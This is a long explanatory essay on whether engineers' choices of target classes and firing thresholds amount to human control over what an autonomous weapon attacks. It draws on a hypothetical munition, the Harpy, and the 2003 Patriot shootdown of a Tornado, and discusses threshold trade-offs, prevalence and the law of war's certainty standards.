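# Do engineers' design choices count as human control over what an autonomous weapon later attacks?

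## What the dispute is about

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already have some, such as warship guns that shoot down incoming missiles and artillery munitions that search for vehicles on the ground below them. The landmine is a crude early example. The person who launches such a weapon does not choose the specific object it hits. Its builders decided months or years earlier what a target must look like to its sensors. Governments, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether those earlier decisions count as human control over the later attack. If they do, a weapon that nobody is watching may still be under human control.

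In a hypothetical case, a battery commander sends a small winged munition to search for armoured vehicles. The commander draws a box on a map, three kilometres on a side, and sets a time limit of forty minutes. The munition flies to the box and circles. An infrared camera and a small radar scan the ground, and software compares each object with stored descriptions of tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and self-propelled guns. The software scores each match from 0 to 1. When a score reaches 0.80, the munition dives on the object and explodes. If nothing reaches 0.80 in forty minutes, it destroys itself. The commander has no video link and cannot call it back.

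The example is invented, but some real weapons come close to it. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), by the British organisation Article 36, describes artillery munitions whose sensors search an area for a signature such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The commander positions the search area shortly before launch but does not choose what the munition strikes within it, which is the first object that fits. The paper warns that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might fit on heat alone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, reports that a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in service in real time and can intervene. The invented munition has no such operator, so any human control over its strikes has to come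 from its design and its launch.

Tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and self-propelled guns are the munition's target classes, the categories of things it may attack. Sensors can't detect a category directly, so the builders also need a target profile for each class, which is the sensor description (shape, heat, radar signal, speed) the weapon uses to recognise members of that class. Article 36 calls the features in a profile "proxy indicators" because they stand in for whatever the user wants to hit. The threshold, here 0.80, is the score an object must reach before the weapon treats it as a target.

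### Who shapes the weapon

Military staff write the requirement. They decide which classes of target justify using a munition, in what terrain and weather the weapon must work, and how many wrong strikes the army will accept. Engineers design the weapon to meet that requirement. They choose the sensors and the learning method, set the threshold for attack, decide what happens when the camera fogs over, and design the screen on which the commander draws the box.

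In the example, software uses machine learning to derive the profiles from a large collection of pictures. Data curators decide whose tanks the pictures show, in which season and from what height, and how many tractors and lorries to include as examples of what not to attack. Labellers mark what each picture shows. Testers choose the conditions of the trials and write up the results for the army that is thinking of buying the weapon. Government lawyers are also involved, or should be, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from which the British organisation takes its name, obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances.

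Each of these people makes design choices, meaning decisions that affect what the weapon will attack and are made before its handover to users.

The user, in the example the battery commander, decides whether to launch, where the box goes, when, and for how long. She can know things about this place on this day that no designer can, for example that refugees are using the valley road or that the farms are bringing in the harvest. But according to the ICRC, users of autonomous weapons probably will not know which person or object will trigger a strike, or precisely when and where it will fall. So the designers choose the type of target and the commander chooses the place and the hour, but no person chooses the particular vehicle.

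### Causing, controlling and being responsible

Suppose that, two years after delivery, the munition gives a tractor in a farmyard a score of 0.83, dives on it and kills a farmhand. People who discuss such a case tend to treat three claims about the weapon's builders as one: that their choices caused the strike, that their choices controlled it, and that they are responsible for it.

The weakest claim is that a design choice caused the strike, and it is very often true. In the everyday sense, a choice is a cause if the strike would not have happened without it. One of the labellers correctly marked up nine thousand thermal pictures for a contractor, who told her only that they were for a vehicle-recognition program. Some showed infantry fighting vehicles from above with their engines warm. Without that batch, the tractor would have scored 0.78 and the munition would have flown on. Her work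 is therefore among the causes of the farmhand's death, as is the farmer's decision to park in the yard with the engine still hot.

Nobody would say that either of them controlled the attack. Control requires some ability to bring about the results one wants and prevent those one doesn't, and the labeller could not have directed the munition toward or away from any target. She is also not responsible, if responsibility means having to answer for the death and deserving blame for it, because her work was accurate and she had no reason to foresee a strike.

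A person can also be responsible for an attack without having controlled it. Suppose a tester saw the munition attack tractors during trials and left this out of his report. If the munition later struck a farmyard, most people would blame him, even though he did not control that strike. The commander who relied on his report chose the place and time, which gave her at least some control, but she may deserve little blame.

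The engineer who set the threshold is the hard case. If she had set it at 0.85, the weapon would not have attacked the tractor. She chose the number deliberately, knowing that it would govern every strike the weapon made and roughly how often a tractor would score above it. She knew and intended far more than the labeller did. But she had never heard of the farm, and by the time anyone parked a tractor there, she could not prevent the strike. The two sides disagree about whether choosing a setting that governs thousands of possible strikes counts as control over this one.

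The policy literature makes the same separation under the name "accountability gap". In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) describe a hypothetical weapon that meets every legal requirement when it works properly but fails and strikes the wrong target. People helped cause the strike by developing, testing, manufacturing and deploying the weapon, but their involvement may have been only causal. The human controller did not choose the targets it struck, so possibly no human would be responsible for the error.

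The claims are hard to separate partly because people usually point to control when they want to justify holding somebody responsible. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016) expect accountability to become more straightforward once states accept a requirement of human control, because whoever exerts the control is accountable. If design counts as control, many people might be accountable, which raises the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people each contributed a little.

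### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "human control" entered this dispute through an argument about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". The campaign group Article 36 compared this with a 2011 doctrine note in which the Ministry of Defence called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without asking a human. The ministry also considered this entirely legal, provided the control system assessed the legal principles properly. Lord Astor's assurance and the ministry's note could both be true if "human control" is read broadly enough.

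Article 36 replied in April 2013 with *Killer Robots*, which called on the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Horowitz and Scharre credit this paper with the first use of the phrase. Article 36 named some minimum requirements. Those who plan an attack need information about the target area, why a specific object has come up as a target, and the effects the weapon will have there. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. Article 36 noted that some human will always set parameters for the weapon's mission, and that this alone is "clearly not sufficient". By that standard, the commander's box in the example is not enough on its own, and the engineer's threshold does not seem to be enough either.

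Seven months later the organisation was less categorical. In its memo for diplomats, the one that discusses artillery munitions, it treated programming target parameters as one of the ways humans control such weapons, along with limits on area and time. It also asked, "To what extent can computer programming operate as a form of 'human' control?"

The words "over individual attacks" make it unclear whether designers have the required control. An attack has a location, a date and people standing nearby, and none of these exists yet when the engineer sets the threshold. If the requirement is control over the *weapon*, she is obviously one of the people who have it, but if it is control over each *attack*, she would need control over an event she knows nothing about. In 2014 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) observed in *Considering how meaningful human control might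 move the discussion forward* that people were starting to use the phrase "meaningful human control" without "over individual attacks". The shorter phrase could mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks, and the institute urged anyone who used it to be explicit about which.

It is also unclear what a single attack can include. The advocacy group Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects. The ICRC counts each time the weapon selects and engages a specific person or object as an attack, and holds that the attack begins when a human activates the weapon. On that reading, the commander must make the legal assessment at launch, judging in advance every strike that might follow.

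Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The *Rolling text* (2025) of its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) provisionally characterises them as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group's final report, of September 2026, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but it gives little guidance on designers' choices. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version dropped the references to design and development. The UN transcript of the closing session records that Turkey said it understood the words on control and judgment not to require constant direct human control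 at every phase of a weapon's use. In November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, as A News reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but it is still undecided whose control the instrument will require.

### Two answers

Some people argue that design choices count as human control because humans write the weapon's software. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog that came out of a 2018 roundtable in Melbourne and does not speak for the ICRC, makes this argument most plainly. Humans write the instructions, and barring malfunctions the instructions determine whether and when the weapon attacks. Someone who uses an autonomous weapon therefore relies on a decision process that a human specified earlier, whereas a soldier with an ordinary weapon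 decides in the moment. More recently, *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published by Just Security, spreads control over the weapon's whole life. Software developers, commanders and operators each hold a share, and operators in some ways hold the least. American diplomats similarly told the GGE that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises little judgment, whereas automation can be a way of implementing judgment. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, call the design side of American policy "control-by-design". Philosophers have tried to make the idea exact with two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, and tracing requires the outcome to lead back to someone who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. On this view, the engineer exercised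 part of the human control over the farmyard strike, perhaps badly.

Those who answer no accept that designers shape the weapon, and most want them to take more care over it. Roff and Moyes treat design and development as a first layer of control that later layers build on, but they deny that it can replace a human judgment about each attack. They hold that this judgment belongs at the tactical level, with a commander who knows the ground, and that orders from the operational or strategic level cannot satisfy the requirement. They also hold that a weapon may not move from one attack to another unless a human orders it to. Article 36 asks for legal decision-making and "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack". The law of war, formally international humanitarian law, is relevant because it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is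 lawful. On this view, the engineer helped shape the weapon, but the strike on the farmyard was under human control only if the commander knew enough about that farmyard to judge the strike.

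## How target classes decide what a weapon can attack

Somebody has to choose the target class, meaning what the weapon looks for, before an engineer can set a threshold. This choice gives designers their most direct influence over later strikes. Self-propelled guns, one of the invented munition's three classes, are a good example because the term is less precise than it sounds.

### From the army's request to the strike

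The army's staff start with a military problem, such as enemy howitzers that fire and drive off before anyone can hit back. They ask for a munition that can destroy self-propelled guns, and government lawyers agree that an enemy army's guns are lawful targets. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own target sets. People choose the category and the criteria for belonging to it, and the weapon searches for members. Once the munition is in service, the commander cannot add a class, such as bridges, though the control screen might let her switch one off.

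Engineers must then define "self-propelled gun" by features that a camera and a radar can measure, and the class gets its real boundaries only at this stage. Many of these guns have a long barrel and a turret on a tracked hull, but others, such as the French Caesar, are howitzers on a lorry chassis. If the engineers include the lorry type, the target profile will be more like that of an ordinary lorry. If they leave it out, the munition will fly past some of the guns the army wanted destroyed. Because the written requirement specified only "self-propelled guns", an engineer may decide this without anyone in the army noticing that there was a choice.

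Computer-vision engineers call the measurable features of an image descriptors. *Combat Code Compliance* (Afina, 2024) is a University of Essex doctoral thesis on how the law of war applies while targeting AI is still in development. Afina explains that descriptors should be distinctive and should still work when viewing conditions change. People can choose descriptors by hand, but in many applications an algorithm finds them, sometimes through calculations too complex for anyone to explain. In those cases, the engineers have set the boundary of the target class but can't say where it is.

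A profile also describes a type of gun regardless of who owns it. Russia and Ukraine use the same Soviet-designed guns, and a camera can't tell them apart by shape. To protect its own artillery, an army has to rely on something outside the profile, such as the position of the commander's box or a radio signal from friendly vehicles.

Nobody takes part in the matching, and the munition's builders also decided that a match score would be enough for it to attack. By contrast, when NATO staffs plan an attack on a known target, the alliance's political council has already limited the kinds of target they may consider. Analysts gather intelligence on the candidate, others check the quality of that intelligence, lawyers advise, and a commander approves. Before firing, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the approved target. Sari, who sets out this sequence from NATO doctrine,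 notes that a weapon searching for members of a class treats a positive match as both validation and approval.

### Radar signals and pictures

How much the builders' choices determine what a weapon hits depends on what its sensors measure. The Harpy is an Israeli munition for destroying air-defence radars. Its users send it to a defined area without needing to know where the radars are, and it can search there for about two and a half hours. It compares radar transmissions with a stored library of signals from known hostile systems, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting.

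As Sari observes, the Harpy confirms its target by the same feature that defines the class. The designers wanted it to attack working enemy air-defence radars, which send out a kind of signal that a tractor does not, however hot its engine is. If the library is accurate, choosing the class comes close to choosing what the weapon will hit, apart from which radars happen to be switched on that day. An enemy could set up a decoy transmitter beside a school, or both sides could operate the same model of radar, but someone can describe these weaknesses to the user in advance.

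The SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli manufacturer Rafael, recognises targets in camera images. Rafael says the bomb's software learns the characteristics of a target type before the strike. In standard use, the pilot selects the type and allocates a particular target to each bomb, so a person still chooses the object. Sari imagines a freer use, in which an army sends such a weapon to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. The software would then classify each object by learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, and its reliability would depend on how well the two corresponded. A self-propelled gun is a lawful target because of what it does in a war, but the camera records only how it looks. The invented munition has the same weakness, which is why a tractor scored 0.83.

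The ICRC says a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of an enemy submarine type is less likely to attack a merchant ship, while a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have repurposed carries a high risk of hitting similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Designers can find features of the submarine that merchant ships lack, but there may be no features that distinguish the soldiers' trucks from the civilians'.

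People are the hardest class to define. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it and fire. States don't agree on a gesture of surrender that a designer could program. The ICRC notes that some read a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. A designer could program some signs of surrender to exclude these soldiers from the class "enemy soldier", but no list would cover every way soldiers surrender. Wounded soldiers, whom the law also protects, may lie still, crawl or wave their arms.

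### Lawful targets that look like everything else

Better recognition would solve only part of the problem, because some lawful targets have no distinctive appearance. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

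Tanks, warships and military radars pass the contribution test by their nature. Other things pass it because of how someone is using them or intends to use them. The ICRC gives the examples of a hotel that temporarily houses troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. It also mentions a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front, which can be a military objective only while it is used that way.

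Tanks are a manageable target class for a designer because their appearance is stable, and the features that identify them also largely show that they are lawful targets. A requisitioned civilian vehicle is harder because it has the same shape and engine heat before the army takes it, on the way to the front, and after the owner gets it back. A sharper camera would not show the change in its legal status. Some uses do leave a mark that a sensor can detect, such as a machine gun bolted to the back of a pickup. Purpose is even harder to detect because it depends on the enemy's intentions.

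The ICRC wants a treaty that would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, and prohibit those that target people. It argues that this would lower the risk of hitting something protected. Some risk would remain, because a wrecked tank still matches the target profile even though destroying it may bring no military advantage.

Civilians pose a different problem because the law defines them by exclusion. A civilian object is anything that is not a military objective, and civilians are, roughly, the people who are not members of the fighting forces. Engineers can collect pictures of tanks, but not of everything that isn't a tank. Afina therefore concludes that developers must limit software that finds its own descriptors to the positive identification of lawful targets. The law treats people and objects as protected unless they meet the criteria for attack,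 so a weapon should attack because the evidence points to a tank, never because it found no signs of a civilian.

The rule doesn't work for targets whose status changes. In Ukraine, civilians have reported Russian troop movements through Diia, a government app originally meant for tasks such as paying taxes and carrying identity documents. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and it is debatable whether sending such a report qualifies. Afina argues that even if it did, Russia could not lawfully treat "users of the app" as a target class. It would have to assess, among other things, whether a particular person's report was consequential enough. The class would be easy to program, but it would include many people who had used the app only for other purposes, such as paying taxes.

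None of this makes indirect evidence unlawful. Afina thinks that targeting software will often need it, and that software is harder to fool when it combines several indicators than when it relies on one. An enemy might mislead image-recognition software by putting a sticker next to a hospital's red cross. Software that also considered the vehicles rushing in and out might still recognise the hospital, although Afina concedes that heavy traffic can also indicate a busy military post.

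Afina's cautionary example is the Al-Amiriyyah air-raid shelter in Baghdad, which the United States bombed from the air in 1991 because it believed the building was a military command centre. The Pentagon pointed to fences and to equipment connected with electromagnetic pulses, and American officials also cited intercepted communications and images of military vehicles. Reporters found signs in Arabic and English marking the building as a shelter. A nursery school, a supermarket and a mosque were nearby. Afina concludes that attackers should check such indicators against many different sources.

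Analysts at a headquarters who have doubts about a building can look for another source, but a small munition in flight has only the camera and radar it took off with, so its builders must decide beforehand which indicators will count. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025), a chapter on military AI, argues that the technology "mechanizes" a body of law whose rules contain relatively indeterminate elements. In the munition, a test of whether an object resembles a stored description replaces the question of whether it contributes to the enemy's military action.

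### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer classified radar contacts, but soldiers decided whether to fire that night, so it was not operating as an autonomous weapon. The case is still relevant because British investigators examined the class definition itself. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry.

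The class was anti-radiation missiles, which, like the Harpy, home in on radar transmissions and so threaten an air-defence battery directly. The Patriot's computer recognised them by characteristics including their flight profile and the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The programmed criteria were "very broad", in the Board's words, because they were based on the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. When the Tornado began its descent towards its base, its flight profile met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

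A broad target class can help protect a Patriot battery's crew, because an army may send the battery anywhere and the crew may die if its computer fails to recognise an unfamiliar missile. But each type of missile added to the class can also lead the computer to include other objects that fly the same way.

The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF interrogation, got no reply, and had about one minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had focused more on generic threats than on Iraqi ones or false alarms. The crew complied with the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. The Board thought that if they had held fire, the aircraft's changing flight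 path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

The crew had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was on its own. It thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

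The Board named eight contributory factors and did not rank them. Besides the classification criteria, it listed:

- the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles
- Patriot firing doctrine and crew training
- the battery's isolation
- the battery's IFF procedures, since it had not loaded the codes for one of the modes that coalition aircraft used
- a fault in the Tornado's own IFF, most likely a power failure, which its crew did not know about
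- aircraft routes and airspace controls that took too little account of the Patriot batteries
- misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF

American accounts explain the shot differently. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reported that US Central Command had described it as "perceived self-defence" in accordance with existing procedures. The site itself blamed the misclassification on the missing communications equipment and called the operators newly trained. The Ministry of Defence calls them fully trained, and both may be true. The British explanation of why the computer classified the Tornado as a missile is more convincing because it identifies the criteria that the aircraft met.

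Whoever wrote those criteria greatly influenced what happened. Their definition put the Tornado in a class that the crew had specific permission to fire on. Because of the label on the screen, the crew believed that they were under attack and that the rules for that class applied. They could have refused to fire, but they had learned to trust the system, and they had a minute and almost no independent information to question it.

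The claim that the people who wrote the criteria controlled the shot is much harder to defend. They presumably did not want the computer to treat a descending British aircraft as a missile. They could not have known that this aircraft's IFF would fail or that this battery would go to war without its communications equipment. The Board said that a working encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the engagement, but it said only that the broad criteria had contributed.

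Someone could have exercised more control by narrowing the criteria to Iraq's known missiles before the fighting began. That would still have been a decision about a class of targets, but one made for a particular enemy and airspace. The Ministry of Defence published some of the Board's twelve recommendations, and none of those includes this change. They cover the Tornado's IFF, airspace planning and the sharing of findings, although one is for British liaison officers to follow up American action on the case.

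The shooting also shows that measuring a signal does not guarantee a narrow target class. The Patriot worked from radar tracks and radio replies, without any images, but aircraft and missiles can share a flight path. The Harpy's designers have more control over its target class because few other things send out the signal it searches for. The Patriot also counted the lack of a friendly reply towards treating the Tornado as a missile. A power failure had probably silenced the aircraft, and the computer's criteria could not distinguish it from an enemy missile, which would never have replied. Afina's rule about positive identification is about software that finds its own descriptors, but it also applies to this older system.

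### Two guns, one profile

Suppose the munition's builders avoid all these mistakes. They drop the lorry-mounted guns, tighten the profile until no tractor matches it, and keep to military objectives by nature. They have then fixed the kind of thing the munition can attack. If it works as intended, it will hit only self-propelled guns, wherever a commander sends it.

If the commander's box contains two identical guns, one in an open field and the other in the yard of a village clinic, both match the target profile, and the munition may attack whichever it scans first. The target class doesn't include any information about the clinic, and the staff who wrote the requirement didn't know about the village. The commander may know about the clinic, but she can't tell the munition which gun to attack. She can only draw a smaller box.

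The engineers could try to close the gap by adding people as another class and programming the munition to break off whenever it detects anyone near a gun. That would spare some bystanders. But the new rule would also apply to a class, whose profile somebody has to write, and an infrared camera would not detect the patients inside the clinic.

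## How the firing threshold trades missed targets against wrong ones

However well the designers define a target class, the munition can only estimate whether an object belongs to it. The estimate is a score from its classifier, the software that sorts what the sensors pick up into targets and everything else. Most self-propelled guns score high and most tractors score low, but their scores overlap. A gun under a camouflage net might score 0.70, while the tractor in the farmyard scored 0.83.

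No threshold makes the munition attack the gun and spare the tractor. At 0.80 it flies past the gun and attacks the tractor. At 0.85 it spares the tractor but also ignores any gun that scores 0.82. At 0.65 it attacks both. A better sensor would shrink the overlap in scores, but with the existing sensor and classifier, moving the threshold can only reduce one kind of mistake by increasing the other.

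In *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), engineers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, calculate this trade-off for a weapon much like the invented one. Their munition sweeps an area once, compares each object with a stored template, and attacks the first one it declares a target. In one example, the area holds one real target and, on average, 25 objects the sensor might mistake for it. With the threshold set so that the munition recognises 56% of real targets, it hits the target on 48% of flights and something else on 20%. Loosening the threshold until it recognises 72% raises hits to 53.5% of flights and wrong attacks to about 32%.

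Loosening the firing threshold further lowers the chance of hitting the target and raises the chance of a wrong attack, because the munition has only one warhead and becomes more likely to use it on something else before reaching the target. At a recognition rate of 95%, the formula gives a hit on 23% of flights and a wrong attack on 77%.

### The value judgment inside the number

Whoever sets a threshold has to decide, knowingly or not, how many wrong attacks a hit is worth. Let p be the probability that an object is a real target. Let B be the benefit of hitting a real target compared with leaving it alone, and L the loss from hitting something else. On average, an attack gains pB and loses (1 − p)L, so it pays when

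pB > (1 − p)L, or, rearranged, p > L / (L + B).

If a wrong attack is as bad as a hit is good, L equals B and attacking is worthwhile above a probability of 0.5. An engineer who sets the threshold at 0.95 treats a wrong attack as 19 times as bad as a hit is good, because 0.95 divided by 0.05 is 19. The invented munition's threshold of 0.80 implies a ratio of 4, and 0.85 would imply about 5.7. The choice between these ratios therefore determined whether the munition attacked the farmyard.

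These ratios are valid only if the engineers have calibrated the classifier so that its scores are probabilities. In a calibrated classifier, about 80% of the objects that score 0.80 are real targets.

The engineer may never have thought about the ratio. Perhaps she chose 0.80 because the army had asked for a weapon that finds 95% of the guns, and 0.80 was the highest threshold that met that requirement. The threshold still implies a ratio, and anyone who approves the threshold accepts that ratio.

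Kish and colleagues cap the probability of a wrong attack, rather than assigning wrong attacks a penalty, and look for the threshold that gives the most hits below the cap. Choosing the cap still means weighing hits against wrong attacks. In their example, an army that keeps the cap at 20% gives up about 5 extra hits per hundred flights to avoid about 12 extra wrong attacks. They write that the cap is "set by the designer or mission planner". The mathematics works either way, but which of them sets it matters a great deal for the question of human control.

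The formula also has a single L for everything the munition might hit by mistake, so an abandoned lorry counts the same as a school bus. The Air Force model has the same limitation, since it counts false targets regardless of who is in them.

The formula also treats each object separately, although a munition that strikes now can't strike a better target later. Kish and colleagues account for this. Without a cap on wrong attacks, the best threshold in two of their three scenarios falls during the flight, because an unused warhead has no value once the search ends. A munition programmed this way could ignore a tractor in the fifth minute and attack it in the thirty-ninth. Lowering the threshold during flight improves the chance of a hit by at most 3.6% in those scenarios, and Kish and colleagues doubt that this always justifies the added complexity.

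### The same settings in two places

How often the munition attacks the wrong thing also depends on prevalence, the share of real targets among all the objects it meets. Suppose the engineer has set the threshold so that the munition detects 95% of real targets and wrongly flags 2% of other objects. This sensor is much better than the one in the Air Force examples, which would wrongly flag about 16% of false targets at the same detection rate. The table shows what happens when many of these munitions examine a total of 1,000 objects and attack everything they flag.

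| Prevalence | Real targets | Real targets attacked | Other objects attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 475 | 10 | 2% |
| 10% | 100 | 95 | 18 | 16% |
| 2% | 20 | 19 | about 20 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 1 | about 1 | about 20 | 95% |

Nearly every attack is right at 50% prevalence, which might describe a column of armour crossing a desert, but half are wrong at 2%, which might describe a farming valley where the enemy has hidden a few guns. The engineer has changed nothing between the two cases, and the munition has a 2% chance of flagging each tractor it examines in every row, but the valley has far more tractors and far fewer guns.

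The score is misleading for the same reason. Suppose the engineers calibrated it on a test set in which half the objects were guns. Of the test objects that scored 0.95, 19 out of 20 were guns, so a gun is 19 times as likely as another object to get that score. In the valley, however, other objects outnumber guns by 49 to 1, so for every 19 guns that score 0.95, 49 other objects will too. An object with that score therefore has a 19 in 68 chance of being a gun, or about 28%. For the tractor's score of 0.83, the chance would be about 9%.

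The rarity of guns in the valley also changes the value judgment behind the threshold. When the engineer chose 0.80, she was in effect treating a wrong attack as four times as bad as a hit is good. In the valley, an object that scores 0.80 has only about a 7.5% probability of being a gun, so attacking it makes sense only for someone who thinks a hit is worth about twelve wrong attacks. She may be horrified by that trade-off, but her munition will attack on those terms wherever guns are this rare. The calculation also assumes that the valley's vehicles look exactly like the ones in the test set and that only the mix of vehicle types differs.

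Weapons engineers have known about the general problem for decades. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, a master's thesis from the same Air Force institute, recounts that people traditionally judged a munition by a single "probability of kill". In 1998 two engineers objected that this figure did not carry over to munitions that search tens of square kilometres. Rosario calculates that the same sensor performs worse as the expected number of false targets rises. He reports that a colleague's computer simulation agreed closely with the theory, and that another colleague tested the ideas on a remote-controlled car that looked for coloured shapes. This work supports the mathematics, but the car's task was very different from a munition's search over farmland.

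### Who controls the share of wrong attacks

The engineer sets the error rates per object, which here means finding 95% of guns and wrongly flagging one in fifty other objects. By choosing the search area and the hour, the commander decides, at least roughly, how many guns and tractors the munition will fly over. Whether half the attacks will be wrong depends on both decisions, so neither woman can work it out alone. The engineer doesn't know the valley, and the commander doesn't know the error rates unless someone provides them in a form she can use.

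In the valley, only 49% of the munition's attacks hit real targets, but a commander told only that it is "95% accurate" may reasonably believe that 95% will. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that meaningful human control requires operators to know that a system is reliable and appropriate to its context. Devitt compares control to archery, in which an expert senses the wind and shoots during a lull. The commander can judge local conditions, but she can't allow for them if nobody has told her how much they change the share of attacks that hit real targets.

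The size of the search box also matters more than a commander might expect. In another scenario, Kish and colleagues give the munition a rough position for one target and have it spiral outward among many false targets. The search extends ten times as far as the typical error in the position, so the munition spends most of the flight over ground where the target almost certainly isn't. With wrong attacks capped at 20%, the best fixed threshold is so strict that the munition hits its target on fewer than 6% of flights. If the threshold can change in flight, performance improves substantially, and the best plan is to switch the sensor off once the munition has left the likely area. A commander could achieve much the same effect by drawing a smaller box.

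People who think design choices can amount to control can reply that the commander could address the prevalence problem by adjusting the threshold. She would enter an estimate of how many guns and how many other vehicles are in the box, and the software would correct the scores, which is easy to program. She could also enter the highest risk of a wrong attack she will accept, so that someone who knows the place would make the value judgment. *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (Kish, 2005), a doctoral dissertation, plots the trade-offs for decision makers designing new systems or operating existing ones.

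Raising the firing threshold to prevent wrong attacks also makes the munition miss many more targets. Suppose 2% of the objects its sensor examines are guns, and the commander wants nine attacks in ten to be right. If the sensor follows the kind of curve that Kish and colleagues use to relate hits to false alarms, the threshold will have to be so strict that the munition finds only about 53% of the guns instead of 95%. On that curve, no usable threshold would make nineteen attacks in twenty right.

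The commander would also need a decent estimate of prevalence, but an army often sends a searching munition because it doesn't know what is in the area. Rosario thinks that intelligence can supply the number of false targets and advises overestimating it when in doubt. This keeps the real risk of a wrong attack below the cap, but the munition misses some real targets. The advice is sensible, but a commander under shellfire has a strong reason to choose an estimate low enough to let the munition attack.

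An army could instead confine the munition to conditions like those in which testers measured its errors. The commander would then have to recognise the conditions but not estimate a number. However, the army could not use the munition in many of the places where it would like to, since an enemy who learned the rule could park his guns among farms. Conditions can also change during the forty-minute flight, for example when refugees turn into the valley. Prevalence also falls as attacks succeed. If the first munitions destroy 19 of the valley's 20 guns, later ones will be searching for a single gun among nearly a thousand other objects, with the results shown in the last row of the table.

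Rosario suggests that a commander might refuse to launch unless a number describing the sensor's quality is at least, say, four times the expected number of false targets. In the first Air Force example, that ratio is exactly four, and the threshold that gives the most hits leads to a wrong attack on about 32% of flights. Whoever sets a rule about tested conditions must therefore also judge how many wrong attacks are acceptable.

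### How certain the law requires an attacker to be

The law of war doesn't require attackers to be free of doubt, and states describe the certainty it does require in different words, which Sari collects from national manuals. The British manual gives a possible target the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt". Norway allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the United States requires an honest and genuine belief held in good faith, which "mere speculation" can't support. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I is much stricter and requires planners to call for more information even if the doubt is slight. Many lawyers reject this as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete.

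Of these, only Norway's test translates easily into a number, since "more likely than not" means a probability above 0.5. The munition passes easily at 50% prevalence, where 98% of the objects it attacks are real targets, and narrowly fails at 2% prevalence, where only 49% are. The test applies to a particular target and everything the attacker knew about it, so an average over many attacks can't settle it. But when nobody looks at the object before the munition dives, the munition's record in similar places is a large part of what anybody knows.

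"Reasonable certainty" would be harder to program. An engineer could decide that it means 0.90 or 0.99, and a British colleague could decide that "substantial doubt" begins when the probability falls below 0.70, but none of these numbers would come from the manuals. Whoever picked one would be settling a question that the states have left to their soldiers' judgment.

Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed level of certainty, because the level the law requires depends on the military advantage at stake and the danger of getting the target wrong. He draws on *Uncertainty in the law of targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019), which argues against treating the required certainty as a single threshold. Michael Schmitt applies the idea to the revised American law of war manual in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023). He argues that an attacker may accept more uncertainty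 when the target is more valuable, but less when a mistake would do more harm. The circumstances the manual lists as relevant include the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from an error, the risk to friendly forces, and the expected military advantage.

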